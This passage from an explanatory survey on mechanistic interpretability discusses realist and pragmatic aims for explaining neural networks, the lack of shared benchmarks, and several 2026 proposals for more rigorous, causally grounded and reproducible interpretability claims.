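Méloux and colleagues don't reject realism, but they say a realist needs evidence that singles out one algorithm, which is a fair demand. The pragmatic aim is easier to test, because one can measure error on a stated set of uses. It is less helpful when people must rely on an explanation in situations they can't sample beforehand. In those situations, an explanation that follows the network's actual mechanism would probably be safer than one that only matches the sampled cases.

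### Standards proposed in 2026

Interpretability researchers still lack widely accepted benchmarks and standards of evaluation, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This is partly because methods have different goals. SAE developers report reconstruction and sparsity, while people who search for circuits report how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and there is no obvious way to compare the two.

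Several proposals from 2026 would change how researchers report their claims. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability papers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It audited ten papers and then another 30, and found no sections devoted to those assumptions. The larger audit used only abstracts and metadata, so its detailed counts are uncertain. One hidden assumption that *Position* describes is that a measurable effect from replacing an activation shows which pathway the network uses. The effect may instead have travelled through a dormant or parallel pathway.

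*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the wording of a claim with the strength of the method behind it, using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals. A probe supports only a claim about association, so it is not enough to conclude that "the network uses this variable". A pilot study applied the ladder to 186 claims from 50 papers, with language models doing most of the annotation.

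*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes shared guidelines that researchers would keep revising through collaborative review. One possible goal is for every laboratory to describe its findings using the same elements (parts of the network, their connections, interventions and measured results), in files that let others recompute the scores. Another is to repeat the main tests on inputs outside the original distribution. If researchers skipped a practice or couldn't follow it, the guidelines would indicate how uncertain their claim was. This would make errors easier to find, but others could still reproduce a spurious alignment.

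*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges four families of methods by whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether others can reproduce them, and whether they predict anything new. None of the four met all three criteria. Probing did best on reproducibility but got only a "maybe" on the other two. SAEs failed on reproducibility, which agrees with EleutherAI's comparison of two training runs.
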